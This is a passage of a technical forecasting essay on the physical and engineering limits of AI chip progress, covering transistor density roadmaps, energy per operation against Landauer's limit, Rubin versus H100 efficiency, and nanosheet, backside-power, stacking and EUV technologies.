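The model's ceiling on speed also needs care because it leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Rubin's 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic is already at least four times the ceiling. The ceiling was a forecast for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so this doesn't refute the model, but as a cap on AI chips it would have been wrong within four years. Epoch AI acknowledged that the model also leaves out stacked designs.

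Epoch AI appears to have made a mistake in converting the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar. It assumes that a GPU lasts three years, or 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so a GPU at the ceiling would perform 10²² to 10²³ operations in its lifetime. Dividing that total by the price of a $10,000 GPU gives 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

The median date of 2030 has held up better than the reasoning behind it. On imec's roadmap, gate pitch falls from about 48 nm in the "2 nm" generation to 42 nm at A10, around 2030, and stays there until at least 2035. Density keeps rising, though, because the cells get shorter. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a rough measure of the area of a logic gate:

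| Generation | Year | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Density relative to "2 nm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 nm" | 2025 | 48 × 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3.2 |

A factor of 3.2 in 13 years is 9.5 percent a year, or a doubling every seven or eight years. The pace in the table is slow throughout, with no sudden stop around 2030.

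### The case that plenty of room is left

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued in 2021 that physical limits were much further away than the industry suggested. Epoch AI summarises the conclusion as saying that density could rise another 20- to 100-fold, with the upper end depending on whether manufacturers can stack circuits without losing much space to wiring and power.

The factor of 20 came from the industry's own plans. Veedrac read the IRDS roadmap as implying about 10⁹ transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with about 5 × 10⁷ on Nvidia's then-current GPUs. Stacking a hundred layers of such circuits, each 40 micrometres thick, would fit a hundred times as many transistors on the same area, in a block 4 mm high. Even that block would contain two billion atoms for every transistor. If each transistor instead occupied a cube of the same width, with ten times that volume allowed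 for wiring and power, it would need 20 million atoms, a hundredth as many.

The atom count shows that the number of atoms is not the constraint, but it doesn't provide a manufacturing method. Most of the obstacles described above (contact resistance, leakage, the cost of printing) would stop a designer from shrinking a transistor long before the number of atoms did. Veedrac acknowledged that no specific technology for the cube-shaped transistor was in view.

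The nearer-term factor of 20 can already be checked against Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors on two dies. If each die is 858 mm², the largest size that can be printed in one exposure, the density is about 2 × 10⁸ transistors per square millimetre, four times the 2021 figure. Reaching 10⁹ by 2028 would take another factor of five in two years. On imec's roadmap, using TSMC's density gain of 1.15 times for the step from "3 nm" to "2 nm", the same chip would reach only about 7 × 10⁸ in 2038.

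Even the fourfold gain overstates progress at the frontier, because GPUs were partly catching up. In 2021, they used "7 nm" and "8 nm" processes, while the best phone and laptop chips were already at "5 nm". Four years later, Veedrac found that the density of the densest chips had risen by only about 35 percent. It would have tripled under the historical trend of doubling every two and a half years. This comparison understates progress a little, since the 2021 leader was ahead of the trend and no "2 nm" chips were out yet. Veedrac still said the evidence favoured those who think Moore's law is in trouble.

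The retrospective also conceded that Veedrac had underestimated how badly on-chip memory scaling would stall and had put too much faith in the number of new technologies under development. Several candidates for replacing conventional memory had gone quiet by 2025, and the writer concluded that novel nanotechnologies rarely reach production, even when ten of them target the same problem. It was still too early to judge stacked logic, on which the largest gains depended.

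### The record of predicted ends

Engineers have predicted the end of shrinking many times, often on good physical grounds. Markov notes that, under a simple diffraction rule, the 193 nm light factories used before EUV should not have printed features smaller than about 69 nm. Yet manufacturers still used it for the most demanding layers of some "7 nm" chips, according to the 2020 IRDS. They distorted the masks to cancel the blur and printed one layer in several exposures. They also got past the 1.3 nm oxide limit by switching to an insulator that responds more strongly to an electric field. Such an insulator can be thicker, and so leak less, while giving the gate the same control.

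In both cases, the calculation was sound for a particular technique, which engineers then replaced. But some predicted limits did hold, including the leakage that ended Dennard scaling. Forecasters have also been too optimistic. According to Markov, the industry's roadmap once had processors reaching 10 GHz at the "45 nm" generation, when real ones ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

The roadmap's more recent editions have kept putting the end of transistor shrinking six to eight years away. The 2015 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the predecessor of the IRDS, forecast that shrinking would end by 2021 because it would no longer pay, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) put the end at around 2024, and the 2020 edition moved it to 2028.

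It would be natural to conclude that engineers keep finding more room. The sizes in the same roadmaps point the other way. The smallest gate pitch in the 2016 edition was 24 nm, and by 2020 it had risen to 38 nm. The earlier figure left only 1 nm for spacers after an 11 nm contact and a 12 nm gate, so it made sense only for transistors standing upright, with the gate's length running vertically. The 2020 edition had dropped those. Dates for the wiring slipped too. The table compares ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) with the 2020 edition on metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from one wire to the next:

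| Tightest metal half-pitch in logic | Date in the 2015 edition | Date in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 2019 | 2022 |
| 10 nm | 2021 | 2025 |
| 8 nm | 2021–24 | 2028 |
| 6 nm | 2024 | not by 2034 |

A later edition, which Veedrac examined in the retrospective, moved the 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm a year after that. The date for 10 nm had slipped four years between editions five years apart, and the date for 8 nm then slipped five years over about the same interval. The half-pitch in production reached 11 nm in the "2 nm" generation, based on the 22 nm pitch given in Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms*. The industry is still moving towards roughly the size it named in 2020, but much more slowly than it planned.

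### Plateau or postponement

This delay could mean that shrinking has nearly stopped because it has become too hard, or that manufacturers have put it off because they found cheaper ways to gain density. The IRDS supports the second explanation, attributing the slower shrinking partly to advanced packaging and partly to designing circuits and manufacturing processes together. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer, for example, makes a cell smaller without shrinking any of its parts. Intel's 18A fits this explanation well, since its density rose by 30 percent while its tightest wires moved slightly further apart. Manufacturers similarly put off EUV for years by adding more exposures with the old light, and adopted it once the extra exposures became the more expensive option.

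Cheaper ways of raising density can't fully explain why shrinking has slowed, because density growth has slowed too. Density rose by a factor of 1.15 in TSMC's latest generation and 1.3 in Intel's, whereas it used to double with each generation. Gate pitch has hardly changed in years. The 2020 IRDS listed 48 nm for the "5 nm" generation, and imec gives about the same for "2 nm". The widely mocked prediction that shrinking would end by 2021 was therefore close to correct for gate pitch. The other ways of raising density will also run out, as Gordon Moore expected of "cleverness" in 1975, because only so many wires can be removed from a cell.

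The evidence therefore supports a plateau in transistor size, with rearrangement making up part of the loss. Whether shrinking has stopped or only been postponed matters less for a forecast than it seems. If manufacturers eventually carry out everything in the roadmap, gate pitch will fall from 48 to 38 nm and metal half-pitch from 11 to 7 nm. Together, these changes would raise density by a factor of 2.0 (48/38 × 11/7), a gain that used to take two years under Moore's law.

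Imec's factor of 3.2 can be divided in a similar way. Cells in the "2 nm" generation are six wiring tracks high, and A3 cells would be three, which accounts for a factor of 2. Closer gates and wires account for the remaining 1.6. More than half of the planned gain therefore depends on rearranging the cell, mainly by stacking one transistor on another. No manufacturer has yet done this in volume production for logic.

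### A range to use, and what would narrow it

A forecaster can reasonably estimate that logic in 2038 will be about 1.5 to 4.5 times as dense as in today's "2 nm" processes.

| Case | What happens | Density in 2038 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Progress stops at A10 | 1.5× | 3% |
| Middle | A3 arrives on time or up to two generations late | 1.9–3.2× | 5–10% |
| High | GPUs reach 10⁹ transistors per mm², ten years after Veedrac's date | 4.4× | 13% |

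The middle case deserves most of the probability. Its lower half deserves more than its upper half because roadmaps have consistently slipped. The low case would require stacked transistors to fail or cost too much. The high case would require more than imec now plans, probably several layers of logic on one chip. Anything beyond the high case, including Veedrac's hundredfold figure, belongs in a separate scenario for new technology rather than in the trend.

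All three cases imply much slower growth than in the recent past, when the number of arithmetic circuits that fit in a given area of an AI chip grew by about 24 percent a year between the "12 nm" and "3 nm" generations. A forecast that extends the price-performance trend assumes that something else will replace most of that growth. These figures cover only logic. Memory on the chip shrinks more slowly, so a whole processor will gain less, and rising wafer prices will offset part of the cost saving.

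The first useful evidence will come from A14 chips, due in 2028 or 2029. Imec's figures imply that these will be 1.22 times as dense as "2 nm" chips. A measured ratio below about 1.15 would favour the low case, and one above 1.3 would favour the upper half of the range. The ratio should be calculated from the dimensions of finished chips, because announcements often quote the gain for the most favourable type of circuit.

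If the next two editions of the IRDS keep the 8 nm half-pitch at 2033, the slippage has stopped. If the date moves to 2036 or later, a forecaster should subtract a generation from the middle case. By the early 2030s, the most informative event will be the first volume production of stacked transistors, which imec expects at A7 in 2033. A delay of more than three years would leave too little time to reach A3 by 2038 and rule out the upper half of the range.

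## Estimating how little energy a computation can use

Under Imec's roadmap, logic would become about three times as dense by 2038. If each switching event still used as much energy as it does now, a chip full of these transistors would produce about three times the heat per unit area at the same speed. Its owner would have to cool it better, slow it down or leave part of it idle. Energy use can therefore stop progress even while more transistors could still fit on a chip.

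### Heat and electricity

Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts on a die of 814 mm², or 86 watts per square centimetre. Nvidia announced its successor, Rubin, at 1.8 kilowatts and has since raised that to 2.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Spread over two dies of the largest printable size, that is 134 watts per square centimetre, though some of the power goes to the memory beside them. Air can't carry away that much heat, so modern data centres pump liquid through metal plates to absorb it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains that less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, and cooling takes much of the rest.

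Developers also have to find the electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while hardware efficiency has improved by about 40 percent a year. Ostrovsky expects that training a frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest power plant in the United States generates about 7 gigawatts, so a developer might have to split the training between sites.

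Money has so far been a tighter limit than energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated that running an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If price-performance keeps growing 49 percent a year and energy efficiency 40 percent, electricity would cost about a fifth as much as the chips after ten years. Ostrovsky argues that companies able to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. They may have to wait for it because grid connections are scarce, but xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

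A forecaster who expects power to run short before money can replace the budget formula with this one:

> training compute = site power × share reaching the GPUs × running time × energy efficiency × utilisation

A 10-gigawatt site uses 8.6 × 10¹⁶ joules in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that 40 percent of the energy used at current sites reaches the GPUs. At that share, a 100-day run on GPUs that can perform 2 × 10¹² FLOP/J, with a utilisation of one third, would total 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Doubling the chips' efficiency would add as much computation as a second 10-gigawatt site.

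### The energy of one switching event

A wire and the transistor gates attached to it act as a capacitor. To raise their voltage from zero to V, the power supply delivers a charge of CV at a voltage of V, which takes an energy of CV². Only half of that ends up in the capacitor:

> energy stored = ∫ C v dv, from 0 to V, = ½CV²

The other half heats the transistor that carried the current. When the output falls again, a second transistor drains the charge to ground, and the stored half also turns into heat. MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) derives this second loss by adding up the power in the transistor over the transition. The transistor's resistance cancels out, so a transistor that conducts better switches faster but wastes just as much energy.

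For a current transistor with the gate on every side, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, computed a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ F). At a supply of 0.7 volts this gives

> CV² = 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.7² ≈ 31 × 10⁻¹⁸ J

or 31 attojoules (aJ). They put the full range at 30 to 50 aJ to allow for stray capacitance.

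Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would save three quarters of the energy. But a transistor needs 60 mV for every tenfold change in current, so at a low supply voltage it either leaks when off or carries too little current when on. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current. The industry's roadmap projects 0.6 volts. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.6 volts would save 27 percent of the switching energy, and lowering it to 0.5 would save about half.

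In theory a logic gate still works at 2 ln 2 × kT/q, or 36 mV, but its transistors then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Other researchers found total energy is lowest near 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that the extra energy leaked during each operation exceeds the switching energy saved. Running at 0.2 volts instead of 0.7 would cut switching energy twelvefold, but the owner would need many more chips to do the same work in the same time. As long as chips cost ten times as much as their electricity, the extra chips would cost more than the electricity saved.

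### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost, however good the switch. The simplest derivation uses a box containing a single gas molecule, which represents 0 if it is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. To erase the bit, the molecule must end up on the left wherever it started. One way is to remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, so the work is

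> W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from half the box to the whole box, = kT ln 2

The gas stays at the same temperature, so all this work leaves as heat. At 300 K, this heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

No machine, whatever its material, can discard random bits while releasing less heat than this limit on average. An AND gate discards information because three of its four possible inputs give an output of 0, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. Operations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs have no such minimum, which is the idea behind reversible computing. Cooling the chip lowers the limit in proportion to temperature but doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator uses at least as much energy to move the heat to room temperature as the cold chip saves.

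Today's 30 to 50 aJ is between 10,000 and 17,000 times Landauer's limit. Ordinary logic can't close most of that gap, because heat would keep flipping the bits. The chance that a bit crosses an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E/kT), which is one half at Landauer's limit, where E is kT ln 2. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, has about 10²⁸ chances for an error in three years. To expect no more than one error, E must be at least 28 × ln 10, or about 64, times kT. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical floor at around 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, which is 75 to 125 times less than today's transistors use. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could use less energy than this.

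### A ceiling for silicon chips

Landauer's limit applies to a bit, and a forecast needs a limit per FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated one for chips of the present kind, meaning digital chips that store bits as electric charge, lose that energy at each switch and keep memory apart from logic. They considered 4-bit arithmetic and added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

> energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

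| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's limit with a margin for reliability |
| N, switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, without and with overhead |
| c, wire capacitance per metre | 20 pF | 200 pF | Today's value and a tenth of it |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch |
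| V, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Published minimums and the industry roadmap |

Their estimate of N, the number of transistors that switch in each operation, starts from a multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, about 300 transistors in all. If a tenth of them switch, N is 30. Real processors have a lot of extra circuitry. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier might need. The upper bound therefore allows for a tenfold overhead and for every transistor switching.

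Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their model because fin-shaped transistors leak only about 0.2 picoamperes each, or a hundredth of a watt in total across the H100's 80 billion transistors. At 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a figure reported for older designs, the chip would leak 520 watts, most of its rated power.

Transistors alone would allow 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. Multiplying the ranges in the table gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for wires. The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The team drew values at random from each range, spread evenly on a log scale, and added the transistor and wire energies. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP/J.

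Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, so the equivalent ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. This is 207 times the H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues summarise the possible improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold. That range covers roughly one standard deviation each way, so under their model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside it.

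The ceiling also limits price-performance, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules of electricity, enough for 10²² sixteen-bit operations at the ceiling.

Two features of the model make the central estimate look generous. First, a supply of 0.1 volts is inconsistent with negligible leakage. Current changes by at most a factor of ten per 60 mV, so a transistor would carry at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. Second, the assumed heat per switch is far below anything on the roadmap. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, each operation can use 210 aJ, enough for four to seven switches of today's transistor. Even the highest value of Q, 1 aJ, would require a capacitance of 4 attofarads at 0.5 volts. That is a sixteenth of the present figure, yet the planned gates are hardly any shorter than today's. If capacitance stayed the same and the supply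 fell to 0.5 volts, the energy per switch would halve. Any further improvement would have to come from shorter wires and fewer switches per operation.

### The room left above a 2026 chip

Dividing NVIDIA's speed ratings for Rubin by 2.3 and by 1.8 kilowatts gives a range for its efficiency. The 8-bit ceiling below uses the same square rule as the 16-bit one.

| Format | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Room left |
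|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130–170× |
| 8-bit | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120–150× |
| 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240–310× |

The 4-bit row shows more room because Rubin is only 8.75 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, rather than 16 times. A factor of 200 is still a reasonable central estimate because the differences between formats are small compared with the uncertainty in the ceiling.

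In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which came out about four years earlier, a gain of 6 to 12 percent a year. Nvidia put most of its effort into shorter formats, and peak ratings also don't reflect improvements in memory and software. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured 5.4 times as much work per megawatt on early Rubin systems as on Blackwell ones when both ran the language model DeepSeek R1. Users benefit from such gains, but most of the gains don't bring the arithmetic closer to its limit.

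### Why another estimate is thousands of times higher

A much higher limit appears in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on how far AI-driven feedback loops could go. Forethought, a research organisation, started from Landauer's limit, rounded to 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, and Forethought rounded this up to 10 to cover intermediate steps:

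> 3 × 10²⁰ erasures/J ÷ 10 erasures/FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J

Current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The 10¹³ figure was optimistic in 2025 but is about right for Rubin's 8-bit speed.

The weak step is converting bits to FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which compares the efficiency of computers with physical limits, cautions that one FLOP involves many bit operations inside the chip. In an ordinary circuit, every wire that changes value overwrites its old value and turns the stored energy into heat, whether or not the final answer depends on it.

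Researchers have counted these changes. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and colleagues (2022), in *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks*, simulated a circuit that multiplies two b-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total of B bits. With random inputs, the average number of bits that flip is

> (0.5b² + b) in the multiplier + (0.5B + 2b) in the adder

For 8-bit numbers and a 32-bit total, this gives 40 + 32 = 72 flips. A multiplication and an addition count as two FLOP, so each FLOP takes 36 flips, 3.6 times Forethought's figure. A detailed simulation of a "5 nm" process agreed well with the count.

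Each flip also switches several transistors. *Explicit Sign-Magnitude Encoders Enable Power-Efficient Multipliers* (Arnold, Bouvier and colleagues at Huawei, 2025) weights every flip in a 4-bit multiplier by the number of transistors in the cells that the wire feeds. The weighted totals per multiplication were 307 for a version of the circuit with 368 transistors and 336 for one with 420. The weighting counts some transistors that don't switch, while the simulation misses brief false transitions that waste energy in real circuits. Still, the result suggests that the lowest value of N used by Ho and colleagues, 30, is too optimistic and that the middle of their range, 300, is about right.

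An 8-bit multiplier is several times larger. The one in *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (Biswas and Jin, 2025) has 2,362 transistors. Scaling up the Huawei scores gives 1,200 to 2,000 switches per multiplication. Including the adder and dividing by two, because a multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, gives roughly 1,000 switches per FLOP. Mamaluy and colleagues also estimate that a multiply-and-add takes thousands of switching events.

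| 8-bit arithmetic | Events per FLOP | Energy per event | FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 10 | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| Bit flips | 36 | kT ln 2 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.0 |
| Transistor switches | 1,000 | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |
| Transistor switches, reliable | 1,000 | 100 kT | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | | | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 |

Counting real switches removes two of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude, and making each switch reliable removes another two. The remaining gain of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which doesn't yet account for wires, is within a factor of about two of the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated.

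Forethought's arithmetic is correct about information, but a machine could approach 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J only if it recovered nearly all the energy of its internal switching and dissipated energy only for the ten lost bits. Ordinary silicon logic cannot do that. Forethought calls the note rough and uses the 200-fold figure for progress within current technology. A forecast for the next 20 years should also use that figure, and include the extra four orders of magnitude only in scenarios where a different kind of computer replaces today's.

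### Turning the ceiling into years

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, gave a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundred times. In late 2025, the AI model Claude estimated that the gain since 2021 was about 2.9× in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and would be roughly 8× by 2028 if the trend held. That projection looks a little high, because 2.9× in four years is about 30 percent a year, and three more years at that rate would bring the total to 6.4×. Reaching 10× would take about 50 percent a year over those three years.

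Cannell's forecast will therefore probably fail if the number format must stay the same. If gains from using fewer bits count, it has already come true, because Rubin is more than ten times as efficient in 4-bit as the H100 is in 16-bit.

The same choice affects how soon chips reach the ceiling. Because the ceiling is for a stated format, only growth within a format counts towards it. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured its rate on the most efficient chips in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's slower trend from 2023 is 26 percent a year. The step from the H100 to Rubin gives 12 percent at best. The number of years to a limit M times above today's efficiency is ln M / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate:

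| Growth per year | 50× | 200× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 26% | 17 years | 23 years | 30 years |
| 12% | 35 years | 47 years | 61 years |

Counting from 2026, efficiency would reach the central estimate of the ceiling in 2042 at the fastest rate and in 2049 at the middle one. It would reach the ceiling as early as 2038 only if growth is fast and the ceiling is low. These dates are probably too early, because improvements tend to get harder near a limit and transistor physics offers only a small part of the 200-fold gain.

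For a forecast of AI before 2040, the growth rate of chip efficiency matters much more than its limit. Ten years of growth at 40 percent a year would make chips 29 times as efficient, while ten years at 12 percent would make them only 3.1 times as efficient. A developer with a fixed supply of electricity would have a ninth as much computation in the slow case, even though efficiency would not have reached the central estimate of the limit in either case.

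## Judging the engineering planned for the next decade

Until about 2030, the growth of chip efficiency will largely depend on processes that manufacturers have already designed. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), TSMC plans to start producing its A12 process in 2029 and says it will be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, the refined "3 nm" process the company introduced in 2024. That is a gain of 18 percent a year over five years (2.3^(1/5) = 1.18). AI chips have recently gained about 40 percent a year in energy efficiency and 49 percent in price-performance. Since gates are hardly getting shorter, most of the planned gain depends on changing the transistor's shape and moving its wiring.

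### Fins and nanosheets

Until about 2011, transistors were flat, with the gate on top of the silicon, and current could leak along paths too deep for the gate to control. Intel's "22 nm" process replaced the flat channel with a fin, a thin upright wall of silicon with the gate wrapped over its top and both sides. In a fin 6 nm wide, no silicon is more than 3 nm from the gate, so the drain has much less influence over the channel.

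Current flows mainly along the surfaces that the gate covers. On a fin 6 nm wide and 50 nm tall, the gate covers the top and both sides, which add up to 106 nm. To get more current, a designer has to add a whole fin, typically about 26 nm from the previous one. As cells got shorter, they had room for fewer fins, and each transistor needs at least one.

Nanosheets get around this by lying flat, one above another. The manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps with insulator and gate metal. Three sheets, each 20 nm wide and 5 nm thick, have 150 nm of surface covered by the gate (3 × 2 × 25), about 40 percent more than a single fin in the same space. Designers can also choose any width. Crystal growth sets the sheets' thickness, so it is easier to control than the width of an etched fin. Thinning the silicon from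 6 to 5 nm cuts the drain's influence in the middle of a 12 nm channel from 14 to 11 percent, according to the formula for the drain's reach.

Samsung was the first to sell nanosheet chips, in 2022, and TSMC followed in 2025 with N2, its "2 nm" process. A table in heise's *Global market leader* lists N2 as offering 10 to 15 percent more speed or 25 to 30 percent less power than N3E, an earlier version of "3 nm", with 1.15 times the density. These gains are modest, given that nanosheets are the biggest change to the transistor in over a decade.

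### Power wiring on the back

In a conventional chip, power and signals share the wiring above the transistors, and both need more room as transistors get denser. Thin power wires also lose voltage. A die that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws about 1,430 amperes. To keep the loss below 5 percent, or 35 millivolts, the total resistance of the path to the transistors must be less than 25 millionths of an ohm. A designer who can't prevent the loss has to raise the supply to 0.735 volts so that the transistors with the largest loss still get 0.7. Most of the chip then runs at a higher voltage than it needs, and its switching energy rises by up to 10 percent ((0.735/0.7)²).

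Back-side power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, where they can be thick. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, bonds the wafer face down to a second one for support, and grinds away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors. It then makes contacts from the back. 李 explains in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that in TSMC's version, vertical contacts reach the source and drain directly, and the gate spacing is the same as in N2P, the improved version of N2.

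TSMC (2024) promised that A16, its first process with back-side power, would run 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P or use 15 to 20 percent less power, with up to 1.10 times the density. Fan (2026) reports in *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* that Intel already uses the technique in 18A and Samsung is developing it. Back-side power supplies current to the busiest circuits more effectively, but it also makes them hotter, because the manufacturer grinds away silicon that would otherwise spread their heat sideways.

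### Transistors stacked on transistors

The n-type and p-type transistors in a logic cell normally sit side by side, with an insulating gap between them that takes up a large part of the cell. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. Manufacturers can etch both from a single tall stack of layers, or finish the lower transistor and bond the silicon for the upper one onto it. The first method requires them to shape and connect parts at the bottom of a deep, narrow trench, and the second requires them to build the upper transistor at temperatures low enough not to damage the lower one.

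Stacking shrinks a cell's area by less than half, because the lower transistor still needs contacts and the wires above still need room. On imec's roadmap, cell height falls from 98 to 80 nm when CFETs arrive at A7 in 2033, which raises density by a factor of 1.23. Later generations would make fuller use of the new structure. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026), TSMC has built CFET ring oscillators and CFET memory cells about 30 percent smaller than nanosheet ones. A ring oscillator, a loop of NOT circuits that switches continuously, demonstrates that the transistors can drive one another, but a processor needs billions of them to work at once. TSMC's processes up to 2029 all use nanosheets.

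### Chips bonded face to face

Manufacturers can also stack finished chips. They polish two surfaces until the copper pads and the insulator around them are nearly level, press the surfaces together, and heat them so that the copper expands and fuses. TSMC's A14 process will support pads 4.5 micrometres apart, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). This spacing allows about 49,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with 625 for solder bumps 40 micrometres apart. TSMC (2026) plans to bond A14 chips to each other from 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of stacked N2 chips.

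Bonding two chips together shortens the wires between circuits and fits more silicon into a package than the lithography machine can print as one die. But the buyer still pays for both chips and for joining them, so price-performance improves only if the shorter connections let the circuits do more work.

Heat limits what designers can stack. Suppose two dies each produce 86 watts per square centimetre, as Nvidia's H100 does, and a cold plate above them carries water at 40 °C. If the path from the top die to the water has a thermal resistance of 0.3 °C per watt per square centimetre, a single die runs 26 °C hotter than the water, at 66 °C. With two dies, twice as much heat takes that path, and the top die reaches 92 °C. Heat from the lower die must also cross both sets of wiring, where the insulation conducts heat poorly. Crossing 20 micrometres of material with a conductivity of 2 watts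 per metre per degree adds another 9 °C, so the lower die reaches about 101 °C. That is around the limit for most processors, and hot spots would exceed it.

Leakage makes matters worse because it increases with temperature. The voltage needed for a tenfold change in current is proportional to absolute temperature, so it rises from 67 millivolts at 66 °C to 74 millivolts at 101 °C. With a threshold of 300 millivolts, leakage as a fraction of the current at threshold therefore increases by a factor of about 2.6.

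Designers prefer to put a cooler chip beneath a hot one. AMD's MI300, for example, has its processors on top of dies that handle memory and communication. To stack two hot processors without producing more heat than one, a designer could run both at 80 percent of their usual voltage and speed. Since power is roughly proportional to speed times voltage squared, each would use about half its usual power (0.8³ = 0.51), and together they would do 1.6 times the work of one. The stack would do more work per watt and per unit of area, but less per dollar of silicon, because it would use twice as much silicon.

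### How EUV machines print smaller patterns

Denser cells also need finer wires, whose spacing depends on lithography. An EUV machine makes its light from droplets of molten tin, each a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. About 50,000 droplets fall through a vacuum chamber every second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into plasma, which emits light at 13.5 nm. A curved mirror gathers this light and directs it through the optics to the mask. More mirrors then project the mask's pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of the original size.

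The machine operates in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light, and it uses mirrors because glass lenses would absorb the light too. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that their reflections add up. Even so, each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent is left after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹).

The smallest pattern a machine can print in one exposure is

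> half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

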